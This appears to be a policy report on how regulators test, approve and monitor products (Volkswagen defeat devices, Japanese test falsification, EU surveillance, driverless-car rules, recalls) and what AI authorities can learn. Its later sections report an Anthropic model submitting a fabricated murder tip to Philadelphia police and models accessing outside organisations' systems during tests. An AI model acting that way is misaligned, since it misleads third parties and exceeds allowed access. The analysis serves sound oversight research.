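The evidence came from tests of three diesel cars on American roads, which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned from West Virginia University in 2013. Engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, on motorways and in the hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for NOx and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed near or below it. Both Volkswagens passed laboratory tests in California.

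Excesses this large, in two cars that passed in the laboratory, pointed to something in the design. Type approval assumes that copies are alike, and the same assumption made these two bad results worrying for every car with those engines. Testing two cars would reveal little about a fault that varies from copy to copy, such as a badly fitted hose.

But the measurements did not reveal the cause, which took more than a year to find. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update in December 2014. Californian officials then retested some of the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after American agencies refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It then said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the cheating software, a number that nobody outside the company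 could have worked out from the road tests.

The choice of test mattered much more than the number of cars. Road tests of two Volkswagens revealed high emissions that laboratory tests would have missed no matter how many cars they covered.

Europe had a warning in 2011, well before the American tests, when the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in approval tests. But no authority traced the high emissions to Volkswagen's software, and they were not in themselves a breach, since the limits applied only to the laboratory test.

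### Falsified tests in Japan

Volkswagen's laboratory results were accurate, but several vehicle makers in Japan gave the government results that they had falsified or obtained improperly. Japanese type approval relies heavily on data from makers' own tests.

In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, the small-car maker Daihatsu admitted rigging side-impact tests on 88,000 cars. That December, an outside committee reported on 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and dating back to 1989. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the sensors used in the cars customers bought. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules. Daihatsu stopped all shipments, and the transport ministry revoked its approvals of three small trucks.

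Other companies followed in 2024. Toyota Industries had measured the power of diesel engines using different control software from that in production cars, which made the results look smoother. The ministry asked 85 companies to check their own records, and by June Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported improper tests on 38 models between them.

False paperwork didn't always mean an unsafe car. Toyota ran one rear-impact test with an 1,800 kg barrier, which made it harsher than the test the rules required, with a 1,100 kg barrier. When the ministry retested Daihatsu's current models, it let production resume in stages, so most apparently met the standards. But Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 cars whose doors might stay locked after a side impact. Before the retests, neither the ministry nor the buyers could tell which cars had a real fault.

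Testing finished cars from dealers would probably have exposed few of these cases, because most of the cars were sound. An authority would have been more likely to find them by repeating a random share of the maker's tests and comparing the results with those in the file, as the college staff did with pollution readings in Gujarat. For an AI system, the authority would also need proof that the provider tested the version it sells. The authority could record a digital fingerprint of the tested software, which changes if anyone alters a single character. This works only if an inspector can copy the software, so it fails for a model that runs only on the provider's servers.

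### Did other carmakers cheat as well?

The dispute over other diesel cars has lasted more than a decade, partly because people use "defeat device" for different things.

The ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) reports roadside measurements of exhaust from passing cars in Milan, Krakow and Prague in 2021 and 2022. The European research project CARES grouped the cars into families by maker, engine size and emission standard, and reported families with at least 100 measurements. Among diesels from before road testing was introduced, the highest emissions were more than ten times the NOx limit. Most families gave similar results in all three cities, which suggests that the cause was in the design, since results would vary more if poor maintenance were the cause.

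The letter concludes that the results "strongly suggest" widespread use of illegal defeat devices. The measurements do not support a conclusion that strong, because a roadside instrument measures only what comes out of the exhaust, not whether software, worn parts or a weak but lawful design caused it. The project also could not match its families to particular approvals, so it asked the authorities to do that and investigate. Families from Volkswagen, Fiat-Chrysler, Daimler and Renault-Nissan were still far above the limits after those manufacturers had announced recalls or software updates, though some owners may never have had the update.

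In rulings from 2020 to 2022, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the ban on defeat devices broadly. Software that weakens emission controls in normal driving is a defeat device, even if it responds to the weather rather than to the test. One case concerned Volkswagen software that kept emissions within the limits only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Much of Europe is below 15°C for most of the year. The law has an exception for protecting the engine, but according to the ICCT letter's summary of the rulings, it covers only immediate risks of damage or accident. It cannot justify a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving.

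The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), decided in London on 10 July, took a much narrower view. About 1.6 million people had brought claims against many carmakers, and the trial examined sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. According to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court, the claimants' lawyers alleged around 40 types of device. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, reports that the judge found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. She dismissed every such allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan.

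Under the High Court's definition, a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than outside it. Claimants cannot win by showing only that the controls work less well on the road.

| | What it examined | Main finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT letter, 2023 | Exhaust from passing cars in three cities | NOx up to more than ten times the limit | Whether illegal software was the cause |
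| EU Court of Justice, 2020–2022 | The meaning of the ban | Weakening the controls for most of the year in normal driving is illegal | How many cars do this |
| High Court, 2026 | 20 sample vehicles and the meaning of the same ban | Prohibited devices in three vehicles | Whether the narrower definition survives an appeal |

The judgment does not contradict the roadside measurements, because both sides in the London case agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test. A car could therefore emit several times the limit on the road and still be lawful.

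The courts differ over the legal definition. The EU court looks mainly at what the software does in normal driving, while the High Court also considers its purpose. They also disagree about what counts as normal driving. The High Court counted only conditions that drivers meet commonly and regularly, and rejected a reading that covers virtually everything a driver could reasonably encounter anywhere in the EU. They are closer on engine protection, since the High Court also required an immediate risk of damage.

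The main dispute of fact is how much extra NOx each piece of software causes. The judge said that analysis on paper would usually not be enough to prove this, and that none of the experts' methods for isolating one setting's effect was entirely satisfactory. If her definition of a defeat device were wrong and a wider one applied, she would have found more of them, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer. Most of the allegations would still have failed, many for lack of proof or because the software worked only outside normal driving.

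The case is not over. The claimants' lawyers and Mercedes-Benz were both considering an appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge held that the Mercedes device did not make the emission controls less effective, so a finding against a maker may not mean extra pollution.

Regulators can enforce a limit on emissions in ordinary driving just by measuring them, whereas enforcing a ban that depends on purpose requires access to the maker's code, documents and engineers. European rules have moved towards measurement on the road since September 2017, when new types of car began to need a road test with portable instruments in addition to the laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, to account for harder conditions and less precise instruments. An AI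 authority could likewise set a minimum standard for results in ordinary use. It could then enforce that standard without having to prove that a provider meant its model to behave better under examination, or that a model had learned to do so by itself.

### One test for every 40,000 new vehicles

The EU's 2018 reform followed the Volkswagen revelations, but the Commission had already concluded in 2013 that cars on the market needed better checks, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. The new rules have applied since September 2020. Each member state must separate the staff who approve vehicles from those who check them later. The Commission can test vehicles itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. Market surveillance authorities can also demand access to a vehicle's software and algorithms.

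Each EU member state must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 motor vehicles newly registered the year before, and never fewer than five. If it runs more than five, at least a fifth of the minimum must be emission tests. The EU registers roughly 12 million new motor vehicles a year, so the combined minimum is about 300 tests.

The figures below show what states of different sizes can learn from their minimum, assuming that inspectors choose vehicles at random, that every test passes and that a test always reveals a fault:

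| New vehicles registered | Minimum tests | Minimum emission tests | All tests pass: rules out failure rates above | Emission tests pass: rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | None | 45% | No information |
| 1 million | 25 | 5 | 11% | 45% |
| 3 million | 75 | 15 | 4% | 18% |

States can do better by sharing results, as the law requires. They can also learn more from the same number of tests by covering more designs.

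The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that its 2023 programme found no non-compliant vehicles in standard laboratory and road tests. One vehicle failed a durability test, which checks whether emission controls still work as a car ages. The programme considers risk and complaints when choosing vehicles, so the lack of failures in the standard tests is somewhat more reassuring than it would be if vehicles were chosen at random.

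A sample with no failures is weak evidence about rare faults. If 30 randomly chosen designs all pass, up to about 10% of designs could still be faulty. Passing the standard tests is also weak evidence about emissions in other conditions, and the Centre found high emissions in some of those. Several petrol cars released a lot of carbon monoxide when the engine worked hard, because the software added fuel to protect the engine. One diesel released a relatively large amount of NOx at high altitude, where its software turned off a system that reduces NOx. National authorities had checked these strategies and, in principle, approved them, so the cars complied with the law.

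The Centre's report on the previous year, *European market surveillance of motor vehicles* (2023), adds that approval procedures cannot verify every requirement, so the Centre's engineers had to devise additional tests. An authority that only repeated the official tests would probably have missed the high-altitude emissions.

Sweden's figures come from a different check, the emission tests that approving authorities have had to run on used cars since 2020. Its agency tested 79 vehicles in 2025 and two failed, a rate of 2.5%. Lindell describes one of the failures as an extreme outlier still under investigation. Even if the agency had picked vehicles at random, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 9%. It picked them partly by risk, so the result doesn't give a rate for all Swedish-approved cars.

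These used-car tests follow designs more closely than the one-in-40,000 rule does. Makers must also test families of similar cars that sell more than 5,000 a year, and a family that sells more than 100,000 needs twice as many tests. The duty ends five years after the last car in the family gets its certificate. But the agency that tests the cars also approved them, so a failure may reflect badly on its own work. Accredited laboratories can run independent tests, but in 2025 none did so for cars that Sweden had approved. The Commission's own programme is stricter and bars the laboratory that did the original approval test from doing the recheck.

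### What happens when the software changes?

A car today can receive new software every few weeks, so it may stop matching the tested sample soon after sale. Under UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other places apply, regulators deal with this mainly by examining how the maker handles updates.

The maker sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures for developing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority or its technical service audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years, according to *Software updates* from RDW, the Dutch approval authority. The maker then checks whether each update affects anything covered by the type approval. A new music player normally doesn't, so the maker can send it out. A change to the braking software might, and if it does, the maker has to go back to the authority, which may extend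 the approval or require new tests. Software identification numbers let inspectors see which approved version a car has.

Unlike an FDA reviewer judging a change control plan, a car authority approves a way of sorting updates without knowing what they will contain. This saves a lot of work, but it means the maker classifies every update first. If the maker wrongly decides that an update doesn't affect the approval, the authority may never look at it. The authority could guard against this by testing cars before and after a random sample of the updates that the maker classed as having no effect on the approval.

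The diesel cases show that an update can matter as much as the original design. Mercedes removed one of the disputed devices in an update in December 2015. But Germany's approval authority accepted Volkswagen's repair software for some cars even though it reduced the emission controls in cold weather, and an environmental group's challenge to that approval reached the EU's Court of Justice. An authority may thus approve a repair and still miss the fault. It is more likely to find the fault later if it can recover the old version. The UN rules help by requiring approval documents to stay available for at least ten years after production of the type ends, according to the text on the legal website Lexploria.

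### How can anyone approve a car that drives itself?

A brake test can cover most of what brakes need to do, but no list of tests can cover everything an automated car will meet on the road.

Serious crashes are also too rare to measure in advance. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than the average driver. A maker can't drive that far on a test track, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the software significantly.

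Regulators have therefore combined several kinds of evidence. A French transport ministry document, DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), describes a UN working group's approach, which combines audits, computer simulation, track tests and road tests. The new UN rules on automated driving use all of these and add monitoring after sale. They apply to systems that do the whole job of driving in defined conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over.

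According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this through an audited safety management system and a safety case, a document that sets out each safety claim with the argument and evidence for it. For example, a maker might claim that its car can handle a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, and support this with thousands of simulated encounters and a smaller number on a track. The authority checks whether the maker has considered the situations it could reasonably foresee.

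The assessor also runs some tests to confirm the maker's claims. According to a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs that explains the draft, the test scenarios can fall inside, at the edge of, or outside the conditions the maker designed the system for. If the assessor varies the tests, a maker can't prepare for them as exactly as Volkswagen prepared for the emission test. After sale, the maker must monitor the cars and report significant safety events, and the cars must record safety data.

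Robotaxi fleets could supply evidence that no test before sale can. Private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 250 million miles in under eight months. But several companies run these fleets, with different software that changes often, so evidence about any one version builds up much more slowly, and only after any faults in it are already on public roads.

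The EU has limited that exposure with a cap. Under its small-series scheme, a type of fully automated vehicle could have no more than 1,500 new registrations a year in the EU, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission lifted the limit in March 2026 for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. A cap reduces the number of people a mistaken approval can harm while evidence comes in, though it doesn't make the approval more accurate. An AI authority could likewise limit the number of users of a new medical chatbot until its first results are available.

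The UN rules are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave their expected start as about a month later. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period on 30 July. After that, the rules will count as adopted, as regulation number 185, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members (at least 13) object. The members that took part in the vote were unanimous, so the rules will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

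Members that apply the regulation will recognise each other's approvals. The United States and China belong to a parallel agreement without mutual recognition. Each country in that agreement decides whether to put the same technical rules into its own law.

The rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Two competent authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree, a weakness that an ordinary brake test lacks. In September 2026 British officials pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements had no matching assessment instructions, according to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs.

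Other papers on that list concern driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. Japan warned that assessors can see little of how such a model makes decisions and may struggle to reproduce a failure or find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands proposed auditing how makers manage their AI, including data, testing and changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would keep the workload manageable, but an audit of procedures can't show how a retrained model will drive. The authority would learn more if it also tested each major update in simulated scenarios the maker had never seen and repeated a few on a track to check the simulator.

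## Do incident reports and recalls catch what earlier checks missed?

Users have to discover any fault that audits and tests miss. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm after sale and rely on recalls to correct the products. In principle this could catch every kind of missed fault, but most harms never lead to a correction.

### How few harms lead to a repair

Someone must notice the harm, connect it with the product and report it. The authority must then see that the report is part of a pattern, investigate and act, and the maker must fix the faulty copies. Suppose a faulty product harms 1,000 people:

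| Step | Assumed share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| They link it to the product | 40% | 200 |
| They report it to the authority | 30% | 60 |
| The authority sees a pattern | 50% | 30 |
| It investigates and acts | 50% | 15 |
| The maker fixes that copy | 67% | 10 |

The last rate is roughly the share of recalled vehicles that American carmakers repaired between 2010 and 2014, and the others are made up for illustration. Only 1% of cases get to the end, even though no single rate looks disastrous.

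An authority doesn't need a report of every case, though. Sixty reports about one product could easily justify a recall that protects everyone else who uses it. Missing reports matter most when a fault is rare. If a fault harms only 20 people, and each case has a 6% chance of becoming a report, the authority has a 29% chance of receiving no reports and about an 11% chance of receiving three or more.

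Because the rates multiply, the lowest one usually offers the most room for improvement. A stricter reporting deadline, for instance, does not help detect harm that nobody has noticed.

### Who checks that a device recall worked?

American medical device recalls depend on the maker at almost every step. All 3,934 recalls that GAO examined were voluntary. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times since it gained the power in 1990, most recently in 1992. Makers nearly always act before an order becomes necessary, so the threat of one may have some effect.

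The FDA has less influence over how a maker carries out a voluntary recall because it can only recommend changes. In one case, FDA staff wanted a device removed from use, but its maker proposed only to change the instructions. The maker agreed to remove it after a series of emails and teleconferences.

The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the maker reporting that its work is done, after judging whether the maker made all reasonable efforts. It missed that goal in 74% of cases. Because the three months start only when the maker says it has finished, this figure doesn't measure how many recalled devices stayed in use. It also appears to cover only the 1,408 recalls that the FDA had closed. In the most serious category, closing a recall took an average of 263 working days, or about a year.

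The checks the FDA skips are a bigger concern than the late paperwork. Officials told GAO they often lack the staff to read makers' progress reports, or to visit hospitals and other customers to see whether they got the recall notice and followed it. Without those checks, the FDA has only the maker's word that the recall worked. The agency tried to hire three more recall staff and a contractor, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 left the posts empty and the contract fell through.

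A small random check would be a cheap partial substitute. If FDA staff phoned 30 randomly chosen customers for each serious recall and all 30 had acted, they could rule out that more than about 10% of customers had failed to act.

GAO also gives an example in which reports did reveal a danger, but the first remedy was too weak. In 2022 FDA staff warned health care providers about a silicone breathing tube after reports that it could block patients' airways. The maker issued a safety notice two days later, but did not tell customers to stop using the tube until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints over about four years, some involving brain injury or death.

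### Reports that arrive late or not at all

Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them could break down and release toxic material into users' lungs. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that the FDA had received hundreds of complaints about the machines over many years before the recall. Philips had received thousands more that it did not pass on before the recall. Some patients learned of the recall only months or years later and kept using their machines in the meantime.

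The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021. These reports record suspected links and don't establish that the machines caused the deaths. News of the recall probably prompted many of them. Philips says the foam caused "no appreciable harm". It agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle lawsuits without admitting fault.

The FDA says it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns. That is hard to reconcile with hundreds of earlier complaints, unless nobody had recognised what they had in common. This is plausible, since the agency receives 8,000 to 16,000 reports per working day.

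Late reports are common too. Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or relevant malfunction. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than 4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived on time and 9% took more than six months, while many of the others lacked usable dates. Three companies accounted for over half of the late reports, so an inspectorate could address much of the problem by visiting a few companies. These figures cannot include reports that makers never sent.

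### Evidence that nobody put together

Evidence of a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars existed years before anyone acted on it. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, could slip out of position if a heavy key ring pulled on it or the driver's knee knocked it. The engine then cut out and the airbags lost power.

Drivers complained of stalling soon after the cars went on sale, but GM treated it as an inconvenience because a driver could still steer a stalled car. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so investigators who later compared older and newer cars struggled to see why only the older ones failed.

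The vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, also had part of the answer. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash linked the position of the switch to the airbags' failure to open. That year a NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, but a panel decided that the data showed no clear trend. GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

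People had noticed the harm and reported it, but for years GM and NHTSA failed to connect the stalling with the airbags. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if incident reports named the product but not the model inside it.

### How a regulator ranks thousands of complaints

NHTSA began reorganising its defects office in 2016. Investigators now rate each potential defect red, yellow or green based on its severity and frequency, and give it a priority score that ranks it against other open issues. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examined whether staff used this system.

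Incident reports and recalls often did not catch what earlier checks missed. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 (41%) had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The auditors then followed the two top-ranked issues in each of the office's five divisions. More than eight months later, five of the ten were still under review without an investigation, and three of those five had a red rating. The ten issues were 771 days old on average.

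Investigations were slow once they began. In samples from 2018, 2019 and 2021, 33 of 35 missed their time targets. Preliminary investigations from the first two years had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. The average for 2021 was 296 days, but half of those investigations were unfinished, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints and judged that 32,482 needed a closer look. It opened 88 investigations, about one for every 370 complaints in that smaller group. This ratio does not show how many faults NHTSA missed, because many complaints describe the same fault and makers often started a recall after talking to NHTSA, before it opened a case. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year.

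Informal talks can bring quicker repairs, but they leave little to check. The auditors describe a case in which NHTSA decided not to investigate because it assumed the manufacturer would soon act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the issue.

The office's defect and recall divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new preliminary investigations stayed at 17 or 18 a year. Some of the new staff may have worked on recalls that never needed an investigation. Still, an AI authority that plans to rank incidents by risk should check regularly that its staff record the scores and that high scores lead to action.

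### Crash reports that don't depend on blame

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies had to report whether or not they thought the system was to blame, so they didn't have to work out the cause before filing, which is one of the weakest steps in incident reporting.

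The reports still depend on what a company knows. A car that automatically sends crash data to its maker will generate more reports than one that doesn't, even if it is no more dangerous. The order also did not require companies to report how many miles the systems had driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the data alone.

A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could establish the omission because the crash was on video, but a regulator will not always have such a record.

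NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. From June, companies had five days to report serious crashes, many of which they previously had to report within one day. They no longer had to report a crash with driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the damage exceeded $1,000.

The extra four days probably do little harm, since a pattern usually takes weeks or months to appear. Losing reports of the less serious crashes could matter more, because these crashes are more frequent than fatal ones and may reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But reviewing the reports takes up the time of staff who already have more complaints than they can investigate. NHTSA could have kept a random sample of the reports instead of dropping them all.

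Regulators have to enforce even a generous reporting deadline. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Why AI errors fit device reports badly

The FDA uses the same reporting system for AI-enabled medical devices as for pumps and implants. The form has fields for the lot number, the serial number and whether the maker can get the device back to examine it. Those fields suit a broken pump, but investigating AI that misreads scans requires other details, such as the software version, the scanner, the hospital's settings and the image itself.

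*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It classified 108 (25%) as possibly involving the AI, but another 148 (35%) gave too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to AI-enabled devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The hundreds of other devices may have been safe, but it is more likely that users rarely recognised or reported the devices' errors.

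Better forms would solve only part of this, because a single AI error is often not a malfunction. Suppose a maker says that its scan reader finds 95% of tumours, and an update cuts this to 90%. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, misses rise from 500 to 1,000. Each miss looks like the ones the maker told doctors to expect, so a doctor has no particular reason to report it. If doctors report 2% of misses, the FDA will receive 20 reports instead of 10, and it will not know how many scans the device read.

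A hospital could detect the change by comparing the software's answers with later diagnoses, such as biopsy results. That takes staff and follow-up data, but it measures the error rate directly and doesn't rely on doctors to file reports.

### What AI companies have to report

Laws on AI incidents differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must report:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
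|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after learning of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
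| California | Large developers of the most advanced models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 15-day and 72-hour limits in the two American states. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must notify the market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance, lists early detection of risks as one of the duty's aims. The Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but the main rules for systems such as hiring tools now start in December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect on those systems before then.

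The EU's definition of a serious incident is unusually wide. It covers violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and physical damage, according to *How to report serious AI incidents*, the law firm OlarteMoure's summary of the draft guidance. Another firm, A&O Shearman, gives the example of discriminatory loan approvals, which a financial company would have to report. The Commission has a separate form for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may make companies somewhat more willing to report.

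But the EU reporting deadline for high-risk systems depends on the provider knowing about an incident and seeing at least a likely link to its system. A bank that never compares its decisions across groups of customers may not discover that its loan software discriminates, so neither it nor the provider would have anything to report. The AI Act partly addresses this by separately requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and deployers to tell them about serious incidents. For harms that nobody complains about, this monitoring matters more than the deadline, because it can begin before anyone suspects a problem.

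### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 shows how much of a delay can come before any deadline starts. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as though it were someone who might know about a case.

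The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make such incidents public | 83 |

The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Almost 90% of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The nine days between discovery and notification would have met a 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have required notification by day 75 instead of day 81.

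Neither state's deadline would probably have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a false tip that misled nobody is far less serious. Those reports also go to the state, so they alone would not have informed the police department.

The police had the tip in their records all along, but it had been marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. It therefore did not mislead investigators, but it also gave nobody a reason to ask who had sent it. A safeguard that prevents harm without alerting anyone can hide the fault that made it necessary.

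After the discovery, Anthropic stopped the automated process and added a check for future tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some on US government websites, as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the Philadelphia tip, but outsiders cannot easily judge the other cases because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

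The tip came from a developer's internal process rather than a product on sale, so it is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary deployers find errors. They may well be slower, since few have Anthropic's staff or records.

### Harms that victims cannot see

The police could at least find the tip once they knew about it. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects sees only a rejection, which looks the same whether the tool was right, wrong or not involved. Patients whose tumours a scan reader missed and customers whom a biased pricing tool overcharged may also be unable to tell that a system failed.

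Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 10% of them suspect that something went wrong, 5% of those connect it with the tool and 20% of those complain, the authority will receive one complaint. Making it easier to complain might double that to two. Telling every applicant about the tool would help more. If that raised the share who make the connection from 5% to 50%, the authority would receive ten complaints.

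New York City received two complaints in two years under its law on automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act gives anyone the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, and gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. These rights could help an applicant who already knows about the tool. But even ten complaints would not prove bias, because no applicant can see how the tool treated everyone else.

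Records of every decision can show disparities between groups. An employer's log might show that a tool passed 30% of 1,000 men and 21% of 1,000 women, a gap far too large to be chance. That would give an inspector good reason to investigate, though it would not show which women deserved to pass.

Making the same comparison by ethnicity requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts companies from using. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widens an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception previously covered providers of high-risk AI systems and now also covers deployers of those systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI. They may use such data only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to look for bias, but employers can still choose not to look.

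Logs are also less reliable than they seem, even for a company with strong technical staff. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The two affected organisations it had contacted by then had not noticed the access.

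That scan missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found the incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed the flagged ones. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

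This is encouraging evidence that a company can search enormous logs, though Anthropic was checking its own records with its own model. It published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The two findings don't conflict, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe. However, a search for serious break-ins may not find other kinds of harm.

The fourth incident also shows why companies need to keep logs for a long time. The AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That rule does not cover Anthropic's internal tests, but a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost its January logs by August.

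Someone must also be responsible for reading the logs. US Representative Casar's office published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and whose job it was to review them. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

Giving outside researchers access can expose gaps that a company has overlooked. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing for the outside review helped uncover an incident before the review began. One case is not enough to tell how often this would happen, but such access requires few resources from an authority.

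Researchers can test some products without the company's cooperation. For example, they could send a hiring tool pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. This can reveal a bias that no applicant could notice, although employers would waste some time on the false applications. Researchers cannot test many internal tools this way. To study those tools, they need records that companies have good reasons to protect, including applicants' personal data. An authority could let approved researchers study the records in a secure setting, and the authority could choose the sample so that the company cannot select the most flattering cases.

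## Can examining a few AI models replace examining the products built on them?

Incident reports, logs and product tests mostly deal with one product at a time. But many products run on the same model, so an authority might do better to examine the model once, much as a single type approval covers every car of that type.

Suppose 10,000 products rest on 20 general-purpose models. An inspector needs ten working days to examine a product and 1,000 to examine a model, and works 220 days a year:

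| What the authority examines | Working days | Inspectors needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every product | 100,000 | 455 |
| Every model | 20,000 | 91 |
| Every model, plus a three-day check of every product | 50,000 | 227 |
| Every model, plus a three-day check of one product in ten | 23,000 | 105 |

These figures are invented, but the saving doesn't depend much on them. Examining every product would take less staff time only if each model examination took more than 5,000 days. Updates are a bigger problem for a small staff. If developers replaced every model every two months, repeating the model examinations would take 545 inspectors, compared with about 2,700 for repeating the product examinations.

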